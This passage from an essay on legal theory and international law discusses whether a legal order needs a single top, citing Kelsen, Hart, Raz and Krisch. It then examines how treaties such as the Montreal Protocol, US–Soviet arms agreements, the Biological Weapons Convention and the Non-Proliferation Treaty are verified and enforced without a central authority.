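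The Court of Justice of the European Union replied in December 2025 with its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025), which held that national courts may not decide the limits of the Union's powers for themselves. If they have doubts, they may only refer a question to the Court of Justice. Wahl (2026) explains in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* that national courts therefore cannot resist EU law by claiming that it violates their country's constitutional identity or exceeds the Union's powers. Germany's Constitutional Court reserves the right to make both claims. It apparently has no such right under EU law, but its judges derive the right from the Basic Law.

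The European court also held that the Polish Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court. In December 2015 a new parliamentary majority had elected three judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled. The Tribunal ruled that this was unconstitutional, but the three took their seats anyway. The European judges could therefore cite Polish constitutional law as the Tribunal had stated it before its membership changed.

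In May 2026, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ordered Poland's Constitutional Tribunal to admit four judges whom parliament had elected but President Karol Nawrocki would not swear in, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026). The Tribunal answered that the Strasbourg court had no authority to decide this.

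The deadlock was broken from within Poland. According to the Kyiv Independent's *EU Commission backs Poland government over constitutional court crisis*, the most senior of the new judges took charge of the Tribunal on 30 October while police faced protesters and opposition politicians outside. In November the Tribunal's judges lifted the immunity of its ousted president, Bogdan Święczkowski, who told reporters he did not recognise the decision, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Polen* (2026). Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026) reported that a disciplinary panel then suspended him for a year. On 4 December eight judges agreed how to divide the backlog of cases, according to the headline of Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK* (2026).

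One could reasonably object that this is not really a dispute between courts. If the Tribunal had lost its independence, its 2021 rulings are better evidence of what a political party wanted than of how constitutional judges behave. But somebody must then decide when a court has stopped being a court, and the two sides in Poland disagree about that. The European court could say who was not properly a judge under EU law, but it could not appoint replacements. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, warns of "legal dualism", a term he uses quite differently from Triepel. He fears that whether Poles accept a judge's authority will come to depend on which party they support.

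## Must a legal order have a top?

German, Italian, American and European judges have each reasoned from a different highest rule. Many theorists see this as a fault in the law, or at least in our understanding of it, because they think a legal order must have a single top. *Addressing Diversity in Post-unitary Theories of Order* (Dellavalle 2015) traces that assumption to the beginnings of Western thought, when people already pictured a well-ordered community as a pyramid and regarded rival orders in one territory as disorder. Legal pluralists hold that several legal orders can govern the same people without an agreed top, and that anyone who wants to rank one above the rest must justify doing so.

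### Why one might expect a hierarchy

One argument that a legal order must have a top is the regress that led Kelsen to his basic norm. If each norm gets its validity from another, the chain must stop somewhere, and whatever it stops at stands above the rest.

Another argument is based on unity. Calling a rule law means that it belongs with other laws and not with the rules of a tennis club, so we need a test of membership. If people used two tests, there would be two bodies of rules, and nobody could say what "the law" required. Kelsen's monism applies this reasoning to the whole world.

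Practical people tend to worry more about conflicts. If a court in one legal order tells an exporter that she has lost her deposit and a court in another tells her she hasn't, she needs to know which to believe. This is why Kirchmair wants a standard common to both legal orders.

In *Legal Monism*, Gragl defends a single legal hierarchy with international law at the top, arguing that it describes existing law better than its rivals do. Critics point out that in many countries a treaty takes effect only after parliament has turned it into a statute, which seems to let national law decide whether the treaty applies. Gragl denies that this refutes monism. A monist can treat it as a division of labour, in which the higher law sets the obligation and each state chooses how to carry it out. On this view, a conflict between a treaty and a constitution occurs within one legal order, like a conflict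 between a statute and a by-law.

Gragl also discusses Kelsen's colleague Adolf Merkl, who held that a legal order can keep a defective act in force until someone with the power to set it aside does so. A monist can therefore say that Italy's ruling on German immunity was valid in Italy and also breached international law, but a pluralist would say the same. If both theories lead to the same legal obligations, we can't tell from legal practice which of them is true.

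*Legal Monism* also makes the moral argument that putting international law first would restore respect for cooperation between states and could help bring about a cosmopolitan order with global democracy and peace. Kelsen had similar hopes but thought the choice of which law to put at the top was political, whereas Gragl considers the primacy of international law inevitable.

If believing that international law is supreme has good effects, that is a reason to spread the belief, but not evidence that it is true. States already have some of the benefit, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention forbids a party to cite its own law to excuse breaching a treaty. The moral value of supremacy also depends on what is supreme, since Yassin Kadi would have had no hearing if the European judges had put the Security Council first.

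### From some ground to one ground

The regress argument contains a logical gap. Let G(y, x) mean that y is a ground of the validity of rule x. At best, the argument establishes the first of these statements, but a single top requires the second:

> ∀x ∃y G(y, x): every valid rule has some ground.
>
> ∃y ∀x G(y, x): some one ground validates every rule.

Even if every chain of legal validity must end, it doesn't follow that a legal order has a single top. Different chains may end in different places, just as the Rhine and the Danube have different sources.

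The monist could close the gap by adding the premise that any two valid rules can be traced back to a common ground. Two chains could not then end at different points, because nothing would lie behind those points to ground them both, so there would have to be exactly one top. But this premise is the unity of law, which the monist set out to prove, so the regress argument can't supply it.

Kelsen's followers find the common ground in chains of authorisation. International law authorises effective governments to make law, so the parking rules of Oxford and of Lyon both trace back to it. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected in 1974 that such chains are an unreliable guide to which laws belong to the same system. *Hans Kelsen and the colony example*, an online note, quotes his example of a colony whose constitution rests on a law of the country that gave it independence. Nigeria's first constitution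 as an independent state, for example, was an order that the British government made in 1960. If authorisation determined which system a law belongs to, Nigerian law would have remained part of British law.

Hart gave a converse example in which the British Parliament passes a "Soviet Laws Validity Act" declaring the law of the Soviet Union valid. Soviet law would then have a basis in a British statute, but it would not become British law, because Soviet courts would go on applying it for their own reasons.

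*The Kelsen-Hart debate* (Vinx, 2016) challenges Hart's criticism of monism, and *In Defence of Kelsenian Monism* (Gragl) answers both Hart and Raz. A Kelsenian could say that Nigerian lawyers presupposed a new basic norm at independence. That is plausible, but it concedes that the chain of authorisation doesn't settle which system a law belongs to. The Kelsenian could instead say that connecting British and Nigerian law is not absurd because both belong to a single world order, but this assumes the existence of such an order, which is the point in dispute.

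Hart also showed how a chain of legal validity can end without a single top. In his account of international law, each basic rule rests on states' acceptance of it, not on a higher rule, so there are as many end points as there are basic rules. States' acceptance of diplomatic immunity and their acceptance of free navigation on the high seas are separate facts, since either could disappear while the other continued. They are therefore two grounds of the same kind, though a monist may argue that acceptance is a single ground for all the rules. Kelsen would insist that a further norm must make acceptance binding, but this brings back a single top only if we agree with him that no fact can end a chain of validity.

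The unity argument is sound for a single legal order, since German judges need a test that tells German law from Polish law, but it doesn't show that there is only one order. Some of its defenders have used it to argue that each nation's law is supreme at home. Dellavalle describes how the German constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee based the unity of law on the unity of a people with a shared history and culture, and how Dieter Grimm, a former constitutional judge, based it on a shared language. If they are right, each people has its own legal order with its own top. Switzerland has four national languages and one constitution, which suggests that even these accounts overstate how much unity a legal order needs.

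A top is neither necessary nor sufficient for resolving legal conflicts. The American constitution is supreme, but it doesn't determine which of two contradictory Texas statutes prevails when both are constitutional. Judges use other rules for that, such as preferring the later statute. Article 103 of the UN Charter settles conflicts between the Charter and other treaties without being the source of those treaties' validity. Kirchmair argues for the need for a common standard, but he says his own theory of how legal orders relate can't resolve every conflict between them.

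A ranking also doesn't help the exporter unless somebody applies it. She needs an official whose answer the other officials will follow. The argument from conflict is therefore mostly about institutions, although its defenders tend to present it as an argument about norms.

### Orders with their own ultimate rules

Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, argued in the 1990s that Europe contained several legal orders, each with its own ultimate rule. He thought the German and European judges could both be right about which rule was highest, since a statement about validity is always made from within some legal order. One order can also recognise another without being its source. The European Union relies on national constitutions to determine who governs its member states, but it didn't create those constitutions.

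This explains the Solange decisions better than monism does, because it doesn't require either court to be mistaken about its own law. But it doesn't help when neither court will give way. MacCormick later placed the competing orders under international law, which would oblige them to settle their differences. Krisch (2011), in *Who is afraid of radical pluralism*, attributes the change mainly to MacCormick's concern for political stability. The revised theory is more reassuring but less convincing, because the European judges in *Kadi* treated international law as another legal order, whose requirements they had to test against their own law.

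Armin von Bogdandy, a German public lawyer, attacked the pyramid for a more practical reason. In *Pluralism, Direct Effect, and the Ultimate Say* (2008), he called monism and dualism "intellectual zombies" and argued that they don't help a judge decide a case. For him, the useful questions are whether a court may apply a treaty rule without a statute, whether it can read national law consistently with the treaty, and whether the rule violates a basic constitutional principle. He thought liberal democracies should be able to refuse a rule on that last ground. *Medellín* supports his view of which questions are useful, because a monist and a dualist could each have accepted either answer in that case.

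### Law between institutions

In *Legal System, Legality, and the State*, Culver and Giudice (2008) object to picturing legal validity as a chain. They find the hierarchy in Hart's account of the Oxfordshire by-law misleading because they think the county council helps to create law just as Parliament does. In their view, law exists where institutions refer to one another's decisions often and seriously enough to form a system.

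Culver and Giudice's main example is a ban on commercial salmon fishing off Greenland, agreed for seven years from the 2007 season. Three private organisations signed it: the Atlantic Salmon Federation in North America, the North Atlantic Salmon Fund in Iceland, and Greenland's organisation of fishermen and hunters. Greenland's home-rule government endorsed the agreement and said it would help enforce it, although it had no power to make treaties. Ten years earlier, 600 licence holders had fished those waters commercially, and under the ban none did. Culver and Giudice think the usual view, that the ban was law only insofar as Greenland's officials adopted it, underrates the organisations that made and maintained it.

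Culver and Giudice reject the label "legal pluralism" because they think law is the same kind of thing inside and outside the state. But they admit that nobody can say in general how much mutual reference is enough. National football associations also refer constantly to the rules of FIFA, the sport's world body. In 2008 Culver and Giudice could exclude football because they required a full legal system to restrict violence, protect property and enforce promises. The salmon agreement doesn't do all that either, so they treated such arrangements as clusters of law that fall short of a system. Their 2010 book, *Legality's borders*, identifies legal institutions by the kinds of norms they use, whatever the content of those norms. Under this test the salmon ban can count as law, but it seems that FIFA's rules can too.

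The theory is more persuasive about how law develops than about which authority prevails in a conflict. The council and Parliament both contribute to English law, but a court can strike down a by-law for conflicting with a statute, and not the reverse. This hierarchy exists because British officials maintain it. There is no comparable hierarchy for the ocean between Iceland and Canada, and the ban worked without one.

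### Reasons to leave the top open

Krisch argues in *The case for pluralism in postnational law* that we often shouldn't want a legal order to have a top. He distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. In institutional pluralism, many bodies share power under common legal rules, which he regards as a kind of constitution. In systemic pluralism, which he defends, each legal order decides for itself when to give way.

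Part of his case is that constitutions are hard to change. The US Constitution gives each state two senators, and even an amendment can't take away a state's equal representation in the Senate without that state's consent. In 1790 the largest state had about thirteen times as many people as the smallest, and the ratio is now nearly seventy to one. Relations beyond the nation state change faster than those within it, so a global constitution might go out of date sooner.

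Krisch also fears that a constitution written today would lock in the advantages of today's powerful states. Some scholars have proposed reading the UN Charter as the world's constitution, but he thinks this would do more to legitimize the Charter's inequalities, including the veto, than to reform them.

Finally, Krisch argues that no level of government is entitled to final authority. A national parliament neglects foreigners affected by its decisions, while global bodies are too remote from voters. Giving every level a veto would cause deadlock, so he would let each level challenge the others but not impose its decisions on them.

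Krisch acknowledges that these arguments have limits. Flexible arrangements can change for the worse as easily as for the better. Weak groups don't always benefit from having several legal orders to appeal to, and he cites research on Indian activists whose victories in one order didn't necessarily carry over to the others. He therefore puts more weight on citizens' right to shape their own political framework. A 2009 working paper with the same title as his chapter argues that people's loyalties are divided among many communities, and that a pluralist order reflects this better than a constitution would.

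But this last argument doesn't always favour pluralism. If German voters decided to give the European court the last word, respect for their choice would support a hierarchy. In a review essay, Shaffer objects that Krisch draws too much on European experience and that some hierarchy is sometimes preferable. This seems right, and Krisch's own arguments support it, since most of them hold only in certain conditions.

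Benvenisti and Harel (2017), in *Embracing the tension between national and international human rights law*, make a stronger claim about one field, international human rights law. They think it deserves priority because it publicly recognises that protecting rights is a state's duty, not a favour. They also think a constitution deserves priority, because through it citizens control their own destiny. They find both claims compelling and conclude that the two kinds of law should have equal standing, which they call "discordant parity". They think the constant tension between the two protects individual liberty. Harel (2024), in *The Tension between the National and ECHR Human Rights Adjudication*, extends the argument to courts and defends a system in which national and international judges can issue conflicting binding decisions.

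Parity works well when one person faces one government. If either court can stop the police from torturing a suspect, the suspect has two chances of protection. It works less well when two people's rights collide, as in a custody dispute, because more protection for one parent may mean less for the other. The argument for parity applies little to rules such as a limit on CFCs, where states mainly need to follow the same rule.

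### Weil's warning about graded norms

Jurists who are not pluralists may also distrust rankings of legal norms. In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983), the French jurist Prosper Weil complained that lawyers were starting to sort norms into grades, from peremptory norms and obligations owed to the whole international community down to "soft law", such as resolutions and declarations that bind nobody but supposedly have some legal force. Weil wanted a clear line between law and everything else, and he wanted all legal rules to be equally binding.

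Weil's reason was that states disagree deeply about values. They can coexist under common rules partly because a rule's legal force doesn't depend on how important anyone thinks it is. Once some rules outrank others, somebody has to decide which ones do, and Weil expected a few states to make that decision in the name of the "international community".

Later events have only partly supported his objection. Few governments would openly oppose the norms on the International Law Commission's list, and the international court did not let peremptory norms override Germany's immunity. But the same court's one-sentence ruling on self-determination under occupation is the kind of ruling he worried about. His objection is weakest against the peremptory norms that states plainly accept. If two governments agreed to trade in slaves, respect for differences in values would be a poor reason to treat their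 agreement as equal to any other treaty.

### Raz's test of authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz proposed a test for judging each institution separately. A body has legitimate authority over someone if that person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the body's directives than by relying on their own judgment. The body should base its directives on those reasons, not on its own convenience. If it passes the test, its directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons and is not just one more thing to consider. Raz later added that deciding correctly must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. For example, a computer might pick a better spouse for someone than they would, but most people would still want to choose for themselves.

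The test concerns legitimacy, so a body that fails it may still make valid law. A body can also have legitimate authority on some matters but not others. In Raz's example, an expert on drugs may have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of medicines but still has reason to follow its traffic rules. Similarly, a government may have reason to defer to an international body on some matters but not others, if we take a government's reasons to be mainly those of the people it serves.

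Rule-making under the Montreal Protocol passes the test when it concerns chemicals the treaty already covers. Every government has a reason to protect its people from ultraviolet light, but none can sensibly choose its own limit without knowing what the others will do. The meeting of the parties can set one limit for all of them. It also allows exceptions for essential uses, which once included asthma inhalers. A meeting that ignored such needs would have a weaker claim to authority. Under the test, the parties have no authority over how a government divides its cuts among its own factories.

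In verification, inspectors' claim to authority depends on what outsiders can find out without them. A government that keeps its promises has a reason to reassure other governments, which may not take its word for it. Inspectors it doesn't control can provide that reassurance, so it has good reason to follow their instructions about access. Their claim is weaker if foreign satellites or air samples could provide the same reassurance.

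The two governments that seized each other's trawlers both have reason to respect their fishing treaty, but each is likely to read it in its own favour. A neutral panel would probably read it better, though it would make some mistakes. That is a good reason for the governments to accept the panel's ruling. It doesn't show that they need a permanent court, since they could choose a new panel for each dispute, and still less that they need a court with power over their other affairs.

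The case for deferring to the Security Council's terrorism sanctions is mixed. Governments have reason to cut off money for terrorism, and a common list stops suspects from moving their funds to whichever country is slowest to act. But governments also have reason not to punish innocent people. The Council's judgement that a group is dangerous may deserve deference, but its listing of a particular person without a hearing does not. The European judges in *Kadi* drew roughly this distinction, though on legal grounds.

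A body can't pass the test just by having a good plan. Much of the value of a common rule comes from others following it, so a government has little reason to obey even an excellent scheme that nobody else obeys. The test also doesn't settle who should apply it, and governments will disagree about whether a given body has passed. But no body is likely to be the best guide in every task, so the test gives little support for placing a single institution above all others.

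### Power and certainty

If no rule decides which legal order prevails, the stronger side may wait until the weaker one gives up. In Halberstam's summary, Krisch's basic point is that politics, not law, governs the relations between legal systems. That may not reassure a weak state. Krisch himself quotes Koskenniemi's complaint that pluralism "ceases to pose demands on the world".

The usual reply is that powerful states also design the institutions at the top. The Security Council outranks other bodies in matters of peace, but its five permanent members can veto action against themselves. This is fair, but it doesn't show that weak states are better off without common institutions. Krisch admits that powerful states may make concessions to win acceptance for a constitution, and may later be held to their own arguments. A small fishing country would probably prefer an imperfect tribunal to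 settling disputes by naval force. But it can have the tribunal without settling whether national or international law is supreme. The objection is therefore a good reason to set up institutions for particular disputes, but a much weaker reason to insist on a highest norm.

Certainty is a harder problem, because individuals can't wait as governments can. *The Intertwinement of Legal Orders* (Riesthuis, 2019) recounts the case of Görgülü, a father who went to court in 2000 to seek custody of his child, then living with foster parents. A district court in Wittenberg gave him sole custody in 2001, but a German appeal court reversed the decision. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had violated his right to family life, but German courts still gave him only part of what he asked for. Later that year the Federal Constitutional Court held that the appeal court should have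 taken the European ruling into account. It added that the Basic Law places constitutional limits on submission to foreign decisions.

He had spent four years in court, and the judges had still not settled how far the European ruling bound them. A clear rule that the European court prevails might have shortened the case. But much of the delay arose within Germany's own court hierarchy, where the district and appeal courts disagreed and the Constitutional Court had at first declined to hear him. People also wait years for a final answer in legal systems with a clear hierarchy. A deadline and an official with a duty to carry out the result would have helped him most. States can provide these by treaty or statute without agreeing on a highest norm. Italy partly did so when it set up a fund for the victims of German forces.

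This answer has limits, because some disputes allow no compromise. José Medellín was executed while two legal orders gave different answers about his right to a review. In such cases, someone must have the power to stop an irreversible act until the courts have finished. That requires a hierarchy of institutions, even if it is narrow and temporary.

### What each side would have to show

Monists would have to show that all the world's legal rules share one ground, not just that each rule has a ground. The best evidence would be courts treating national statutes as invalid for breaching international law, even where their own constitution does not tell them to. At present, courts that give treaties priority usually cite their constitution as the reason. Anyone who wants a supreme institution must make a separate case that it would do a particular job better than the states or courts now doing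 it, after allowing for its mistakes and the difficulty of correcting them.

Pluralists can win the logical argument without showing that their arrangement works well. To show that it does, they would need evidence that open conflicts usually end in tolerable settlements, and that the weaker side gets more from these settlements than its strength alone would secure. A fair assessment would include the rulings that governments quietly ignored and the years that people like Görgülü spent waiting.

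## How treaties without a ruler have held or failed

When one party breaks a treaty, the others can stop meeting their own obligations, withhold something else the offender wants, or withdraw. Some treaties have held for decades on this basis, but the Soviet Union broke another on a huge scale almost as soon as it signed.

### What the law allows after a breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties respond to a "material breach", defined as repudiating the treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may on its own suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party except the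 offender may suspend its own obligations towards all the others. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because if one of five states secretly rearms, the other four can't protect themselves by rearming against that state alone. Article 60 doesn't allow parties to suspend rules that protect people, so a government may not mistreat prisoners of war even if its enemy does.

Suspension is slow if states follow the procedure. A state must tell the other parties what it plans to do and why, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement, and after a year either can ask for conciliation. While the treaty is suspended, the parties must not obstruct its resumption. A state that learns of a breach and carries on as before may lose its right to invoke that breach.

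A state taking countermeasures, the modern and peaceful form of the self-help Kelsen described, still has its treaty obligation, but the law excuses it for not performing because it is responding to an earlier wrong. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. These never became a treaty, but Chatham House reports that lawyers generally regard the article recognising the right to countermeasures as a statement of customary law. A state may direct countermeasures only at the offender, and only to make it comply or repair the damage, not to punish it. Countermeasures may not violate fundamental human rights.

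Countermeasures must also be proportionate. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* requires them to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". In 1978 France stopped Pan American from transferring its Paris passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by moving to bar Air France from Los Angeles, and arbitrators did not find this clearly disproportionate. But when Hungary abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory, the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate.

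A government that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk, because if there was no earlier breach, it has committed one itself. The bigger problem is that countermeasures favour strong states. One member of the International Law Commission warned, according to a United Nations record of the debate, that weak states' responses "might be confined to diplomatic protest notes". The law is also unsettled on whether states not injured by a breach may take countermeasures for the common good. That matters for the ozone layer, since one factory's CFCs harm no country much more than the others.

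Finally, a state can leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight arms-control and environmental regimes and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their clauses mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Arms treaties typically let a state withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences required six. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on battleships lapsed two years later.

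If a treaty has no exit clause, a party generally can't leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then it must give a year's notice. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of the state's consent, and radically transformed what the state still had to do.

These rules distinguish leaving a treaty from cheating on it. A state that gives notice lets the others prepare, while a state that cheats hopes the others will keep complying.

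### The arithmetic of self-enforcement

These remedies deter cheating only if governments expect one another to use them. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) describes an agreement with no outside enforcer, in which each party stops cooperating only if it would gain more now than it expects to lose later.

Suppose two states agree to limit a weapon. In each period, each state gets R if both keep the limit and P if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T and the other gets the lowest payoff. T is greater than R, which makes cheating tempting, and R is greater than P. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the states played it once, both would cheat, even though both would do better if both kept the limit.

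Now suppose the two states play this game indefinitely. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A government that cares little about the future, or doubts that the agreement will last, has a low d. Each state observes the limit until it discovers cheating, then abandons it for good. A state can cheat for k periods before the other responds.

A state that keeps the limit forever gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). One that cheats gets T for k periods and P after that, which adds up to [(1 − dᵏ)T + dᵏP]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − dᵏ)T + dᵏP, or, after rearranging:

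> dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other state responds after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If it responds after four, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. A government with a d of 0.8 would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second. Its total value from restraint is 15, while its total from cheating is 9 if the response comes after one period and 16.8 if it comes after four.

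The same retaliation deters more when it comes sooner, so better verification can partly make up for weak punishment. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, measures how hard an agreement is to monitor by the delay before states can detect or respond to cheating. If they could respond instantly, cheating would bring no short-term gain. But good monitoring may not be enough if the gain from cheating is large. If the payoff from cheating (T) rises to 9, the weight states give the next period relative to the current one (d) must reach 0.75 for cooperation to hold when the response comes after one period, and about 0.93 when it comes after four.

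Nobody can measure these payoffs for a real treaty, and the model leaves out a lot, including how states agree on terms. Fearon points out that they must first bargain over which of several possible deals to enforce. Caring about the future can make bargaining harder, because a government that expects an agreement to last has more reason to hold out for a better one.

Threats are also harder to make believable when there are many parties. An FAO paper on environmental agreements finds that in one version of the repeated game, a d of one half is enough for any number of countries to cooperate, but that such an agreement may still not be self-enforcing. If one country in a hundred started polluting again, the other ninety-nine would harm themselves by doing the same, so they would be tempted to forgive it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore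 considered only threats that the parties would not want to renegotiate afterwards, and found that agreements relying on such threats could achieve little.

### Six regimes and four tasks

The model treats the states as doing everything themselves. Real regimes share out the work in various ways:

| Regime | Rules | Verification | Judging | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Meeting of the parties | Parties' own reports, plus scientists' air measurements | Committee of ten parties, then all parties | Trade bans on outsiders, control of aid |
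| US–Soviet arms treaties | The two governments | Each side's satellites and inspectors | Joint commission that can't impose a ruling | Each side's threat to build more or leave |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The parties, by consensus | None | Security Council, on complaint | Whatever states or the Security Council choose to do |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The parties | International inspectors | The inspectors' governing board | Security Council and individual states |
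| World Trade Organization | Members, by consensus | Members watch one another | Panels, with appeals until 2019 | Tariffs by the winning state |
| Financial Action Task Force | Members, by consensus | Experts from other governments | The full membership | Banks and investors |

### Montreal's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol forbids its parties to trade CFCs with states outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers or its customers. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade, and eventually every country joined. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the protocol's success to the threat of trade restrictions. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that Barrett thinks climate negotiators can learn from the protocol, since their 2015 Paris Agreement does not assure countries that the others will do their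 part.

The Montreal Protocol has worked very well. Its parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, the worldwide phase-out of CFCs was complete by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

However, phasing out CFCs may have been an unusually easy problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that reasonable substitutes were available and that for most countries the benefits outweighed the costs. Influential states also had reason to act alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring over $1 trillion in benefits even if nobody else did it. On those figures, the United States would have lost by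 cheating, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. This explains why the largest producer supported the treaty. Countries with much less at stake probably joined more because of the trade ban and the fund that paid their costs.

The protocol has also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and global emissions soon fell back. The violators seem to have been companies rather than the government, so the model doesn't fit exactly. But they operated for about six years before anyone responded, and scientists discovered the breach through data from research stations rather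 than the parties' reports.

The Montreal Protocol will again use a trade ban, this time on HFCs. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that the protocol itself had encouraged HFCs as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and they blame the lack of any authority to coordinate environmental treaties. The ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the HFC amendment doesn't start until 2033. If most of the 22 countries still outside it in late 2026 join shortly before the ban starts, that will be good evidence that trade bans work.

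### Satellites, inspectors and the arms race

The United States and the Soviet Union had no authority above them and little trust in each other. They relied on satellites to verify their 1972 arms treaties, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 therefore let each side send inspectors to the other's bases, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

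The treaty on missile defences is a good example of how rivals can enforce an agreement. It allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. No court could decide the matter, but the United States made further arms agreements depend on removing the radar. In 1989, six years after the radar was spotted, the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviets agreed to dismantle it.

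The United States and Russia (the Soviet Union until 1991) had about 63,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986 and about 8,000 in their military stockpiles in 2025. The treaties don't account for all of this reduction. The Cold War ended, the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty or any inspections. Good relations may have produced both the treaties and the cuts. Still, each side learned things from inspections that it could not have learned from friendly statements, and the inspections continued long after relations had soured. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

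These agreements have nearly all ended, mostly through open withdrawal. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states. It left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, alleging American breaches, and as Finke notes, that treaty has since expired. Its expiry in February 2026 left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time in over fifty years. Each side can verify that the other is complying, but verification doesn't ensure that either will want another treaty.

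### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon and has 189 parties, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and President Boris Yeltsin didn't admit that the programme had existed until 1992. With the payoffs in the example above, a state that expected to cheat for twenty years before anyone responded would need a yearly d of nearly 0.97 to prefer restraint.

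The lack of inspectors explains only part of this. Inspectors might have missed much of the programme, because vaccines and weapons can come from similar equipment. Some Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. The convention likewise deserves only part of the credit for states that complied. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that germs were much use in war.

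States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. When Russia brought a complaint about laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council in 2022, only China voted with it for an investigation. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having biological weapons programmes, and Russia makes similar accusations against the United States. No one in the regime has the job of finding out who is right. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, from April 2026, predicts that states would find it hard to agree on new or expanded obligations in the present political climate.

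### The nuclear inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors check each country's records of its nuclear material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. If the agency's board of 35 governments finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the state to the Security Council. This verification system is the most centralised among the six regimes, and many proposals for an international AI agency take it as a model.

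In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and three of those, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991.

Sceptics say that most countries never wanted a nuclear bomb, or relied on an American promise to defend them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for security, to give up weapons work. Such reasons must explain a good deal of the restraint. But a government that forgoes the bomb also wants to know that its neighbours have done the same, and it can't learn that from an American promise. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reduce that uncertainty, although they failed to detect Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf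 War. The agency has since sought wider access through an optional additional agreement.

Enforcement is much weaker than verification. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The next year North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that its withdrawal took effect almost immediately, although the treaty requires three months' notice. Many parties don't accept that it ever left. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed haven't made it disarm. According to Finke, no other state has used the exit clause.

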